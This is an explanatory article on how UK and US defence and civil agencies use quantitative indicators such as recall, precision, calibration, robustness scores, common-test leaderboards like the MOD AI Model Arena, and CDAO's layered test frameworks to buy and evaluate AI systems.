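# Quantitative indicators of AI safety and reliability in defence and government procurement

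## How governments buy AI and what a procurement indicator measures

Procurement indicators of AI safety and reliability are numbers or ratings that help an official decide whether to buy an AI system, put it into service or keep it there. Some are test scores, such as the share of ships that a detector finds in satellite images. Others are risk ratings, or contract conditions that a supplier must meet. Each indicator is based on one or more metrics, which are defined quantities calculated from test or service data. Defence ministries and civil departments in the United Kingdom and the United States use several kinds of indicator, and there is no agreement on which should influence decisions.

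Government buyers need these indicators because the official who signs the contract usually cannot inspect the model. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of internal parameters, and these generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of its inputs and outputs, according to the *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) from the US Department of Defense (DoD), which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025. The official must still compare rival suppliers' claims, accept or reject what is delivered, and answer for it if it fails.

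Few government buyers have a technical expert available. For *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office examined 13 AI purchases. Officials at all five agencies in the review said they had too little access to specialists such as data scientists and software engineers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs, staff buying a system to help assess benefit claims struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier. A good indicator only partly makes up for this shortage, because choosing one requires much the same expertise.

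### From requirement to retirement

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, divides a typical military purchase into six phases, from assessing a need to a final review. It notes that for AI these phases often overlap and repeat. Following the buyer's decisions makes it easier to see where quantitative indicators are used.

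The first step in procurement is to define how good the system has to be. DoD funded the early work on Maven, a programme that uses computer vision to pick out potential targets in imagery for people to assess, without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability quickly. Officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told GAO that, as a result, they could not hold suppliers to account for their weekly deliverables. The officials are now writing metrics and model performance requirements before they award follow-on contracts.

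Such a requirement is hard to write. The Department of Defense advises its testers that comparisons like "detects targets as well as humans" are difficult to establish. They don't specify whether the standard is the best human or the average one, or whether typical or peak performance counts. A fixed threshold, say detecting 90% of vessels above a stated length in stated weather, removes that ambiguity, but someone then has to justify the choice of 90%.

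Next the buyer chooses a supplier, and needs figures that allow a fair comparison. Guidance from the US Office of Management and Budget in April 2025 encourages agencies to test products before awarding a contract. For independent evaluations, it tells them to use data that the supplier cannot see and that resembles the data the product will handle in service as closely as possible. Maven's managers told GAO that they award relatively small contracts to several suppliers and test the results before committing to a larger purchase.

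At acceptance, the buyer checks whether the delivered system meets the contract. The indicator at this stage is a pass/fail threshold, and its usefulness depends on what the contract lets the buyer see. The buyer must negotiate access to training data, development records and built-in diagnostic tools beforehand, and suppliers may regard such material as their intellectual property.

An AI system's performance can drift after acceptance, so the buyer needs to keep measuring it and to set a level at which somebody must act. Contracts do not always provide for this. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency bought a planning tool through an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, then found that its terms did not let them require testing after the award. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, looked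 for the same gap in the rules by taking a hypothetical targeting programme through the planning documents of the Software Acquisition Pathway, DoD's main route for buying software. They found that the rules explicitly support planning tests, provided that programme staff also consult supplementary AI guidance. The rules only partly specify how to detect drift, when to retrain a model and what performance to require in service. A single analyst made these judgments about the written rules, and what programme offices do may differ.

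With each update to an AI system, the buyer has to decide whether the new version is better and worth the price. The General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other federal agencies, runs a fixed set of tests on the chat models it offers them, partly because new versions often cost much more.

Deciding whether to retire a system also requires a comparison, this time with the alternatives, so an accuracy score alone is not enough. In January 2023 the Department of Veterans Affairs dropped SoKat, a system that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thinking. Officials had concluded that it did not improve on existing tools by enough to justify the extra cost.

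### Testing the model and testing the system

The figures behind these decisions come from two kinds of testing. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter of advice to the US Department of the Air Force (DAF), defines both. Developmental testing helps engineers during design and checks that a product meets its technical specifications and its contract. Operational testing measures whether representative users can accomplish a mission with the product in conditions as close to combat as possible. For aircraft, the two have traditionally been separate phases. A design that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing, and one that passes goes to the field.

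The National Academies committee concluded that this division does not hold for AI, because developmental work never ends. Deployed models are certain to encounter conditions that their training data did not contain, so developers have to keep retraining them, and each retrained model needs testing again under both old and new conditions.

A model's score describes only how the model performs on a file of test data, but the government buys a system that also includes sensors, hardware, other software and the people who act on the model's output. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI, testers may evaluate the model by itself, but they must also evaluate it together with the rest of the system and its human users. The manual also requires them to consider whether compressing a model to fit a smaller computer has changed its behaviour.

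### The basic metrics

Many of the AI systems that armed forces buy are classifiers, models that predict whether a label such as "ship" applies to an input. For a ship classifier, a true positive (TP) is a ship that it reports, and a false negative (FN) is a ship that it misses. A false positive (FP) is a report of a ship where there is none, and a true negative (TN) is a scene without ships in which it reports none. The standard metrics are ratios calculated from the counts of these four outcomes.

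In an invented example, a ship detector examines 10,000 image tiles, 100 of which contain a vessel of interest. It flags 90 of these tiles and misses 10. It also raises false alarms on 198 (2%) of the other 9,900 tiles and correctly passes over the remaining 9,702. A second, worthless detector answers "no ship" for every tile.

| Metric | What it measures | Formula | Ship detector | Always "no ship" |
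|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all answers that are right | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 97.9% | 99% |
| Recall | Share of real ships found | TP / (TP + FN) | 90% | 0% |
| False alarm rate | Share of shipless tiles that set off an alarm | FP / (FP + TN) | 2% | 0% |
| Precision | Share of alarms that are real | TP / (TP + FP) | 31% | undefined (no alarms) |

A system that never reports a ship can score higher on accuracy than one that finds ships, because nearly all the sea is empty and accuracy rewards correct answers about empty sea. The Department of Defense makes the same point with a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack, which would be 99.99999% accurate and useless. The department also advises testers that a wrong metric can do more harm than none. For example, a contract that paid for accuracy would pay more for the system that never finds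 a ship.

Precision has a trap of its own, because it depends on how common ships are. If p is the share of tiles with a ship, r the recall and f the false alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

With ships in 1% of tiles, the detector's precision is 31%. If half the tiles in the test set held ships, precision would be 98% with the same recall and false alarm rate. A buyer who compares two suppliers' precision figures without knowing the share of tiles with ships in each test set may be seeing a difference between the test sets rather than the detectors. The term "false alarm rate" is also ambiguous, because some people use it for the share of alarms that are false, which for this detector is 69%, not 2%.

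Suppliers sometimes combine precision and recall into a single figure, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The detector scores 0.46, and so does a far more cautious one that finds only 31 of the 100 ships and raises 3 false alarms. A coastguard looking for a boat in distress would want the first detector, while a crew with a single aircraft to send out might prefer the second. The Department of Defense warns that decision makers on most real missions have a preference between models with equal F1 scores. The same model can usually be set either way, because lowering the confidence at which it raises an alarm finds more ships but produces more false alarms.

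These figures describe only the model, but the system also includes the analyst who checks its alarms. If the analyst has time to check only 100 of the detector's 288 alarms and picks them at random, the analyst will confirm about 31 ships. The model and analyst together therefore have a recall of 31%, compared with 90% for the model alone.

Two further properties cannot be calculated from the four counts alone. Calibration is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated detector marks tiles as 80% likely to hold a ship, about 80% of them do; in symbols, P(ship | stated confidence c) = c. If a detector gives 200 tiles that mark and only 120 hold ships, the true share is 60% and the model is overconfident by 20 percentage points. The expected calibration error, a common summary measure, groups outputs by confidence and averages the size of this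 gap across the groups, weighting each group by its number of outputs. Calibration matters when a person has to decide how far to rely on a particular alarm.

Robustness is how well a system copes with inputs that are unusual, degraded or outside its design. It has no single formula, so a tester can report either the loss in recall (recall on clear images minus recall on degraded ones) or the lowest recall in any of the stated conditions. An average recall of 90% could consist of 97% in clear weather and 55% in haze, if five-sixths of the ships in the test appeared in clear weather. The Department of Defense cautions that tuning a learned model for better average performance can make its worst performance worse, so a buyer who specifies only the average may get a more dangerous system.

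### What learned software does to reliability figures

In engineering, reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time, or number of uses, under stated conditions. Policy documents often use the word more broadly. Under DoD's ethical principles, a reliable AI system has well-defined uses, and its safety, security and effectiveness are tested and assured within those uses. Military buyers have long quantified the reliability of hardware, usually as mean time between failures, which is total operating hours divided by the number of failures. If ten radios each run for 1,000 hours and there are five failures in total, the mean time between failures is 2,000 hours. If failures occur at a constant rate, the probability of running for t hours without one is e^(−t / 2,000), or about 95% for a 100-hour mission.

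The calculation works because hours stand in for exposure to whatever causes failure, such as wear, heat or vibration. This assumption already fitted ordinary software poorly, since code does not wear out, and it fits learned software worse. A ship detector fails on particular images, so a thousand faultless hours over calm water are little evidence that it will work in haze. Small changes in the input can cause large changes in the output, so success on one test input is weak evidence of success on similar ones. The item under test also changes, because retraining replaces it, and even training twice on the same data can produce two different models.

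Goussac and Boulanin write that AI is difficult to put through acceptance testing, which for aircraft or missiles relies on behaviour that engineers can predict, measure and replicate. It is difficult to prove mathematically that a machine learning system will behave correctly, so testers depend mainly on simulation and operational trials, which show only some of the ways a system may fail. Procurement agencies can wait until a product meets the established standards or look for new metrics that suit AI.

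The new metrics have developed slowly. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) summarises a talk given at a Stanford University workshop in October 2019 by Andrew Lohn of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Lohn concluded that metrics and evaluations did not yet exist in "sufficiently mature forms" to make it easy to license AI for defence use. The licensing he had in mind was similar to the licensing of people. Authorities would have to decide which tasks need a separate licence and how much a system can change before it needs a new one.

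Official guidance has grown a good deal since then, but the gap remains. Staff at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not yet exist because AI services vary so much. The Department of Defense (DoD) manual on operational testing, as issued in December 2024, excludes generative AI until test procedures for it mature. Seven months later, DoD signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies.

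### The rival views

People who accept all of this still disagree about which figures to give the decision maker. Some want a common test that ranks suppliers' systems, as the UK Ministry of Defence is trying with its AI Model Arena. This helps most when the buyer is choosing between products, and it assumes that one test can represent many different uses. Much of the US testing community would rather test each system on its own mission, with its own users. That makes the figures more relevant to the decision, but also more expensive to produce and hard to compare across programmes.

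UK defence policy, chiefly the directive JSP 936, leans towards a third approach. Officials rate the risk of a use, and the project team argues, with evidence, that the system is acceptable for that use. Test scores are then one part of a case that somebody has to judge.

The remaining critics question the use of procurement indicators at all. Some think the numbers will reassure officials about systems that nobody understands well enough to measure. Others, many of them in industry, think governments already demand too much process. Representatives of the defence technology companies Palantir and Anduril told a UK parliamentary committee that AI product timelines run to weeks or months. A traditional military purchase can take decades, according to Goussac and Boulanin.

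## Ranking suppliers' systems on a common government test

Suppliers choose the test data behind the figures they present to buyers, and as the ship detector's precision showed, that choice can affect the figures more than the quality of the product does. If the government runs every detector on the same images and counts errors by the same rules, differences in score come from the detectors themselves or from chance.

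Fawcett (2025), in *The AI Model Arena*, complains of companies that offer slick demonstrations and optimistic claims but lack real-world performance data. He writes for Advai, the British company that built the UK's common test, so he has a product to promote. Still, a demonstration is weak evidence because the supplier usually picks the inputs. It shows that the system can work at least once but gives no estimate of how often it fails. Officials can examine systems more closely through expert reviews or pilots, but Fawcett argues that reviews are slow and inconsistent, and that pilots are expensive and often fail to produce the evidence a buyer needs.

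A common test may also help small firms. The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) spends 39% of its procurement budget with its ten largest suppliers, according to *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US research institute. Much of the UK's leading AI talent works in start-ups and in specialist firms that built their business with civilian customers. Such a firm may have no record of large defence contracts and few people to write bids. If its detector scores higher than a large contractor's on the same test, an official can use the score to justify choosing it.

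An automated test also lets a buyer test every supplier's system without paying for a field trial of each. Suppose that 100 suppliers want to sell a detector, that an automated test costs £2,000 per model and that a field trial costs £200,000. Trials of all 100 would cost £20 million, so in practice the buyer would read the written bids and hold trials for a handful. Testing all 100 automatically and then holding trials for the best five would cost £1.2 million. The argument does not depend much on these invented prices. The automated test has to get a good system into the final five more often than reading the bids would, but it does not have to identify the single best one.

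### How the AI Model Arena works

The UK Ministry of Defence is trying this approach with the AI Model Arena, a platform that runs the same tests on rival suppliers' models. According to the ministry's *Launching the AI Model Arena* (2025), its Defence AI Centre developed the platform with Advai and the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a government fund that backs security technology. Advai specialises in making AI fail. It began working for the armed forces in 2020, when the Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA), which funds defence research by outside companies, started paying it to develop attacks on AI models and defences against them (DASA, *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, 2025).

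The Arena grew out of a Royal Navy trial. The Navy worked with Advai and the Accelerated Capability Environment, a Home Office unit that tackles public-sector data problems, on what the Ministry of Defence describes as its first independent side-by-side testing of models from several suppliers. The ministry says this approach led to more confident purchasing decisions, but its announcement omits the number of models tested, their scores and what the Navy bought afterwards. The trial is therefore evidence that the ministry can run such a test, but it is unclear whether the test leads it to better systems.

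A competition in the Arena starts with a use case, such as detecting objects in images or retrieving information from documents. The part of the armed forces with that need acts as the customer and works with Advai to design tests that will produce the evidence for a purchasing decision. MOD wants the tests to reflect defence requirements such as those in JSP 936.

Suppliers then prepare their models with either open-source training data or MOD data, according to DSEI Gateway's *UK to launch AI Model Arena to support suppliers* (2025), an article on a defence trade fair's news site. They submit the trained models through a common API, which lets the same testing software send inputs to every model and collect its answers. A ministry spokesperson told the site that the Arena assesses every supplier "automatically, against the same criteria".

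The tests cover performance, reliability, robustness and security. Fawcett defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as consistent behaviour in edge conditions, and security as consistent behaviour in hostile ones. Engineers define reliability more strictly. For a ship detector, testers might measure performance as recall on ordinary images, reliability as how much recall varies from one ordinary day to another, and robustness as how far it drops in haze. They could test security with a misleading pattern painted on a deck. Advai has developed printable patterns of this kind with government scientists, and its chief executive, David Sully, told DASA that the patterns could make a drone mistake a van for a tree.

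Advai puts the results on a secure dashboard with live leaderboards. The buyer receives comparable scores, information about how and where each model fails, and a record it can later use to justify the decision to an auditor. Suppliers receive feedback for improving their models. MOD intends to pass the most promising models to the Defence Tech Scaler and its other innovation programmes, where procurement teams can investigate them.

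Fawcett rejects the word "benchmarking" for the Arena. He argues that traditional benchmarks score models on narrow, fixed datasets, and that developers can train a model to do well on a known test without making it dependable in use. The Arena instead places models in scenarios with imperfect data, shifting conditions and attempts at deception. A military buyer probably learns more from these scenarios than from a set of clean images. But the comparison is fair only if every model faces the same conditions and the same attempts at deception. Someone therefore has to choose these in advance, and a model can still do well under the chosen conditions and poorly under others.

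Fawcett of Advai also writes that an organisation can use the Arena to evaluate up to 20 times as many models as in a traditional pilot, in half the time and for less money. With 20 times as many models, the cost per model would be less than a twentieth of the pilot's. He names no pilot and gives no prices or durations, so a buyer cannot check the figures. The comparison is also uneven because a pilot can show how people use a system in their own workplace, which an automated test of a model cannot do.

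### The Arena since its launch

The Arena went live in March 2026, as MOD had planned, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence* (2026), a law firm's commentary on military AI contracts. MOD planned for the Arena to test up to 100 models at once, but does not appear to have published how many have been tested so far.

A competition that the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) opened in September 2026 gives the clearest view of the Arena in use. In its *UK4 Notice*, dated 3 September, MOD sought computer-vision models to detect military objects for autonomous drones working as a swarm in land operations. A copy of the notice on Stotles, a tender-tracking site, lists the value as £2.5 million and the closing date as 15 September.

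MOD planned the competition in three stages. In Stage 1, from 16 September to 11 October, it would test suppliers' models on the detection task. Suppliers who got through would work closely with military users and increasingly representative data from 14 to 30 October, before MOD began its evaluations. In early 2027, the suppliers chosen for Stage 3 will develop their models further and try to show that they would be suitable long-term partners for MOD. MOD left the details of the Stage 1 dataset and scoring to a supplier briefing, and did not say in the public notice whether suppliers could see the images used to score their models.

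The timetable shows the speed that attracts officials to automated scoring. The first two stages were only three days apart, which is very little time for experts to read and compare many proposals. The short timetable also weakens the promise of equal competition. Suppliers had twelve days between the notice and the closing date, and had to register with both the Arena and Commercial X, a purchasing branch of MOD. A small company with a working detector could manage that, but one that still had to build a detector would have struggled, and large firms are more likely to have a suitable product already.

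Neither the results nor the number of entrants was public by early December 2026. When MOD has finished, it will be able to see whether the models that scored best in Stage 1 also did best with military users in Stage 2. If they did not, officials would have reason to doubt the automated scores, even if the Arena had produced them fairly.

CSIS regards the Arena as a working pilot that MOD should make permanent. The brief's recommendations show that it still needs secure funding, more use cases, a published forward plan that suppliers can prepare for, and facilities for testing at the appropriate classification levels. It also lacks a defined way to use its results in monitoring systems in service. Pressure to rely on the Arena may grow in the meantime, because officials with three months to choose a supplier have little time for long trials. Since April 2026, MOD has sent software and AI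 purchases through a three-month fast lane, whereas it previously took an average of 6.5 years to award contracts worth more than £20 million.

### Common tests in the United States

DoD has looked for tools to do a similar job across a wider range of work. In early 2026, DoD and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked companies to propose an evaluation harness and a way of creating benchmarks for a project DoD named Mystic Depot. A harness is software that connects to a model, gives it tasks and scores what it does. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework* is a trade-press summary of the project.

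Under this plan, the government defines the benchmarks, and companies supply the method for writing them, along with training materials. The method has to start from a particular mission, identify the capabilities it needs, and break each one into tasks that a tester can measure. For an analyst who summarises intelligence reports, the tasks might include finding the relevant reports and noticing where two of them conflict.

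DoD also wants benchmarks that distinguish levels of performance. If every model scores between 97% and 99%, their order on the leaderboard may mean very little. Another requirement is a baseline from open models, which anyone can download. A supplier's score of 80% looks less impressive if a free model scores 78%, and a ranking of only commercial products would omit that comparison.

The benchmarks are meant to cover unclassified, secret and top secret work, and to be hard for suppliers to game. Classification would restrict who can see some of the test material, but companies without clearances would find it harder to understand a poor result. The buyer would receive evaluation reports and could test new models as they are released. DoD also wants to compare people working with AI against people alone and AI alone. That would catch cases like the earlier example, in which the detector was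 good but an overloaded analyst could not check all its alarms.

In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, launched a more open programme called the AI Technology Evaluation, which hosts tests that other organisations supply. Under the road map from NIST (2026), a data provider submits a meaningful task and an original dataset that others cannot access. Model providers submit models, and NIST runs them in a closed environment so that nobody can train on the test data. The data provider learns how leading models perform on its own problem. A government department could therefore compare products on its own images without giving those images to the companies.

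NIST will also publish a leaderboard that names each model and gives its score, the metric and a measure of uncertainty. The uncertainty matters to buyers because a one-point gap between two models may be smaller than the error in either score. Participation is voluntary, so a company that expects a poor result can decline to take part. The best model on the leaderboard may therefore not be the best on the market. In MOD's drone competition, by contrast, a supplier that wanted the work had to enter.

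The NIST programme is still too small to guide many purchases. It started with three tests and results from only one model, so it could not yet rank systems. The tests involve image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety, according to the programme's web page, *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. NIST hopes eventually to offer hundreds of tests and to accept sensitive but unclassified government data, which would exclude secret military imagery.

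The General Services Administration (GSA) both tests and buys chat models for civil agencies. Its tests stay the same, so it can weigh a new version's improvement against the higher price. If a new model cost three times as much and raised the score from 82 to 84, an agency that mainly drafts routine letters might keep the old one. Fixed tests stay useful only while suppliers cannot see the questions, which are hard to keep secret if the tester has to send them to a model on a supplier's computers.

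### How the weights decide the winner

A test that measures several properties gives the buyer several scores, and a leaderboard with a single order has to combine them. The usual method is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁ × performance + w₂ × reliability + w₃ × robustness + w₄ × security,

where the four weights add up to 1. Neither MOD nor Advai gives a formula in its public description of the Arena, which may well show the categories separately. An invented example shows how much would depend on the formula.

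| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Reliability | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Robustness | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Security | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Overall, with equal weights of 0.25 | 0.788 | **0.825** |
| Overall, with weights of 0.5, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15 | **0.850** | 0.835 |

System A performs better in ordinary conditions, and system B copes better with bad weather and attack. If the buyer weights all four categories equally, B wins. On the same scores, A wins if the buyer gives 50% of the weight to performance, 20% to reliability and 15% to each of the other two categories. If the buyer sets a weight for performance and divides the rest equally among the other three categories, A wins once performance counts for more than about 45% of the total.

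No test can determine the right weights, because they depend on the buyer's mission and on which failures would be worst. Under the weights that favour A, an extra 0.03 on performance makes up for a loss of 0.10 on robustness. That may be reasonable for a system that sorts archived photographs, but a crew searching for survivors in a storm would want robustness to count for much more.

How the tester defines each score can matter just as much. Suppose the performance score is recall on clear images and the robustness score is recall on hazy ones. A tester might reasonably define robustness as the share of clear-weather recall that survives in haze. Robustness then becomes 0.60 / 0.95 = 0.63 for A and 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94 for B. With the weights that previously favoured A, B now leads by 0.856 to 0.855. The official reading the leaderboard may never hear about this small technical decision.

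Minimum scores avoid some of this problem because a high score in one category can no longer offset a low score in another. If the buyer requires at least 0.70 in every category, A fails on robustness and B passes. But someone has to choose the minimums too, and requiring 0.90 for performance would eliminate B.

Officials can at least choose the weights and definitions before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust them to suit a favoured supplier. They can also recalculate the ranking with every set of weights a sensible user might defend. If the order keeps changing, as it does here, they need to see the four separate scores and know each system's weaknesses, because an overall score would give the false impression that one system is simply better.

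### Using the scores as a first screen

Defenders of common tests can answer much of this criticism by pointing out that buyers do not have to choose the top-ranked system. The Ministry of Defence presents the Arena as a way to sort candidates before more comprehensive pre-deployment testing. Under this approach, both A and B would proceed to a trial, where users could find out whether A's trouble with haze matters for their work. The drone competition works similarly. A good result in Stage 1 earns a supplier two weeks with military users but does not guarantee a place in Stage 3.

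This is a good reply when the shortlist is generous. With 100 entrants and five places, the difficulty moves to the cut-off, where a small change in the weights can decide which system comes fifth and which comes sixth. The trial gives officials another chance to catch a poor system, but they will probably never find out if the test eliminated a good one. A buyer could estimate how often this happens by giving trials to a few randomly chosen rejected systems, at some extra cost.

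The reply also holds only if fuller testing follows. In its announcement, MOD goes beyond screening and predicts that automation will ultimately "deliver the same insight as more intensive review techniques" in much less time. An official who believed that would have little reason to pay for the intensive review. MOD has offered no comparison of the two methods to support its prediction, and the Arena's tests would have to improve a great deal to show what happens when a model becomes part of a larger system.

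The law firm Hogan Lovells gives a fictional example of what a test before deployment can miss. A UK defence organisation buys a tool called Raven Assist to help analysts sort sensor data. A contractor later connects its output to another system, and the output becomes one of several inputs to a decision about where to send a drone. The model may be as accurate as when it was bought, but its errors now have different consequences. The firm thinks the Arena could expose some such problems early if buyers and suppliers use it to explore deployment limits and integration risks as well as to compare performance.

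## Measuring each system against its mission in US defence testing

Many US defence testers conclude from cases like Raven Assist that a score is meaningful only for a stated task, user and environment, and that each programme should therefore choose measures that fit its mission.

MITRE (2022), a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, argued in a briefing on AI testing that statistical measures are useful but do not address how AI enables the mission. A detector that finds 90% of boats may be good enough for counting a fishing fleet, because an analyst can adjust the total for the missing 10%. If a rescue aircraft's crew uses the same detector to look for life rafts, the detector misses one raft in ten, and adjusting the total does not help the crew find it.

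Testing in mission conditions also matters because, as the Department of Defense cautions in its guidebook on developmental testing, no theory predicts where the behaviour of most machine learning systems will change abruptly. By contrast, an aircraft's behaviour usually changes gradually with height and speed, and engineers know from physics where it will change abruptly, such as near the speed of sound. They also know from research on people that conversation by radio suffers sharply once the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. A machine learning system's failures may be scattered through ordinary conditions instead of occurring at the extremes. A detector's good results on images from the Baltic are therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in the Persian Gulf, and a navy that plans to use it in the Gulf needs to test it on images from there.

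These ideas gradually gained official support. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created to advise it, called for "an entirely new type" of testing. It wanted the armed services to test continuously, from writing requirements through to maintenance. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) applied the commission's argument to the Air Force. Its committee saw a problem of authority as well as method, because test centres, cyber units and operational units would all have to change how they worked. It therefore recommended that the Secretary of the Air Force appoint a general or senior civilian, experienced in both AI and testing, with the power to make those changes.

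### One system through four layers of tests

In May 2024 the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads DoD's adoption of AI, published four test frameworks that apply the mission-specific approach, as a first step towards more detailed guidance (CDAO, 2024). They cover the model, its integration into a system, its use by people, and its performance in operations. They list things to consider when planning tests, so each programme sets its own thresholds. They were still on CDAO's website in July 2026.

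An invented example shows how the measures change from one layer to the next. A navy wants a drone to spot smugglers' boats early enough for a patrol vessel to intercept them. The table uses the same 200 boats for all four layers to keep the arithmetic simple, although real testers would use different boats, and different numbers of them, for each layer.

| Layer | Question | What testers examine | Measure for the drone | Result |
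|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | How well does the model work on suitable data? | Data integrity, bias, resilience, drift | Boats detected in test images | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Systems integration | Does the model work inside the whole system? | Functionality, reliability, interoperability, compatibility, security | Boats for which an alert reaches the operator | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Human-systems integration | Does the system help people understand and decide? | Trust, mental workload, transparency | Boats that the operator confirms | 136 of 200 (68%) |
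| Operational | Can the unit carry out its mission? | Effectiveness, suitability, survivability | Boats intercepted | 102 of 200 (51%) |

At the model layer, testers should choose which aspects of performance to measure based on the system and its mission, according to CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024). The smugglers use small boats, so a high score on container ships is irrelevant. Testers would check whether the people labelling the images had mistaken buoys for boats, and whether the model was systematically worse at finding wooden hulls. They would also report results by weather, because the overall score of 90% might combine 97% in clear weather with 55% in haze, as in an earlier example.

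Systems integration testing begins when engineers put the model on the drone. The drone's computer is too small for the full model, so they compress it, and the compressed model finds 172 boats instead of 180. The radio link then fails to deliver 12 of the alerts, leaving 160. A programme manager who sees only the final 80% might ask the supplier for a better model. If testers report the two losses separately, the manager can see that the radio link caused a larger loss than compression did.

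For the third layer, CDAO asks whether the system helps people to observe their surroundings, make informed decisions and carry out their missions. Suppose the operator receives 300 false alerts as well as the 160 real ones. The operator confirms 136 of the real alerts (85%) and rejects 285 of the false ones (95%). These two percentages are practical measures of trust, because an operator who trusted the drone too much would accept more of the false alerts, and one who trusted it too little would reject more of the real ones. The operator's review also raises precision from 35% (160 of 460 alerts) to 90% (136 of the 151 that the operator accepts), but lowers the share of boats found from 80% to 68%.

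Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, argue that defence testing has concentrated on the performance and reliability of the technology rather than on its integration with operators. In the example, a contract that rewarded only the model's recall would give the supplier no reason to improve the operator's display, even though a clearer display might help the navy more.

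In operational testing, the patrol vessel reaches 102 of the 136 confirmed boats in time, and the others escape. The tests should also include realistic adversaries who can adapt. If smugglers learn that the drone detects boats poorly in haze and start making half their trips in it, the model's average recall drops from 90% to 76%, though the model is unchanged. Testers would also report suitability (whether the unit can keep the drone working with its own crews and spare parts) and survivability (whether the drone can withstand attack).

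The four layers can be combined in a simple equation:

share intercepted = recall on the drone × share of alerts delivered × share confirmed × share reached in time

= 0.86 × 0.93 × 0.85 × 0.75 = 0.51.

The equation shows how much each improvement would raise the share of boats intercepted. If the compressed model found every boat and the other three rates stayed the same, the navy would still intercept only about 59% of them.

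Those rates may change, however. Suppose the supplier makes the detector more sensitive, which raises recall on the drone from 86% to 92% but produces many more false alarms. The operator now has less time for each alert and confirms only 70% of the real ones. The share intercepted falls to 0.92 × 0.93 × 0.70 × 0.75, or 45%. This is probably the best argument for mission-specific measures, because a common test of models would have shown an improvement, at least on recall.

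Testers also need to compare the mission figure with the result achieved without the new system. An interception rate of 51% would be disappointing if patrols without the drone already caught 50% of smugglers, and impressive if they caught 20%. Testers therefore have to measure the existing method in similar conditions, which adds to the cost of the trial.

### Average and worst cases in developmental testing

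DoD's February 2025 guidebook gives test teams more technical advice. One of its main recommendations is to measure average and worst-case performance separately, because methods that suit one may not work for the other.

Testers traditionally use a statistical method called design of experiments to estimate performance across a range of conditions. They test the system at a few settings and estimate how it performs in between. If the drone's detector has a recall of 92% at a height of 1,000 metres and 88% at 3,000 metres, a tester would expect about 90% at 2,000 metres. That estimate relies on performance changing smoothly between the two heights, but a learned detector might do far worse at 2,000 metres when the sun reflects off the water at a particular angle. The Department of Defense warns that design of experiments tends to overestimate how predictable such systems are and to miss their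 worst behaviour.

DoD suggests that testers search for the worst cases by using each result to choose the next test. If the detector misses a boat in light haze, the testers might keep the haze and vary the angle of the sun until they find conditions in which it misses most boats. Such a search can take thousands of trials, so the software that automates it needs a simulator that officials have accredited as realistic enough for the purpose. In some cases testers can also use formal methods, or mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour, to calculate an upper limit on the size of a trained model's errors.

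Worst-case figures from a search and from a proof mean different things. If recall was 20% in the worst conditions that testers found, performance can be at least that bad. A proof that errors stay below a limit rules out anything worse than that limit, provided the proof's assumptions hold. A week-long search will probably find worse cases than a day-long one, so a careless official might favour the system that was tested less.

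DoD also wants testers to connect model metrics to mission metrics, as the drone equation does. It takes this step from the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testers first work out what could go wrong in the mission and which measurements would reveal it. They then measure those risks and report the results so leaders can weigh the risks against the benefits. For the drone, a leader might accept more false alarms in return for more interceptions, but only after learning how many wasted trips the patrol vessel would make.

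DoD expects testers to give decision makers more information about reliability than they are used to receiving. Testers have to define measures beyond mean time between failures and keep the full history of results. The history matters because a single figure can hide instability. Two detectors might both have a recall of 90% today, but if one has scored between 89% and 91% in every version and the other between 70% and 95%, a buyer has more reason to worry about the second one's next update.

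DoD policy also requires that commanders be able to notice when an AI system behaves in unintended ways and switch it off, which an average score cannot measure. Testers therefore need to test the off switch as well as the detector. They might record the share of malfunctions that operators notice, and the time from the start of a malfunction until the system stops. For autonomous weapons, a review panel must check the plans for such testing before formal development starts. A second review before fielding checks that the testing was adequate and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

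The guidebook is advisory, so programmes can depart from it. DoD described it as an initial release that would probably need updating, and planned to add more on generative AI and on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Suppliers and officials who rely on it should therefore state which edition they mean.

### The rules for operational testing

DoD Manual 5000.101 is more binding. It took effect on 9 December 2024 and applies to operational and live-fire testing, the latter of which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does. Programmes on the department's oversight list need approval from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to depart from the manual.

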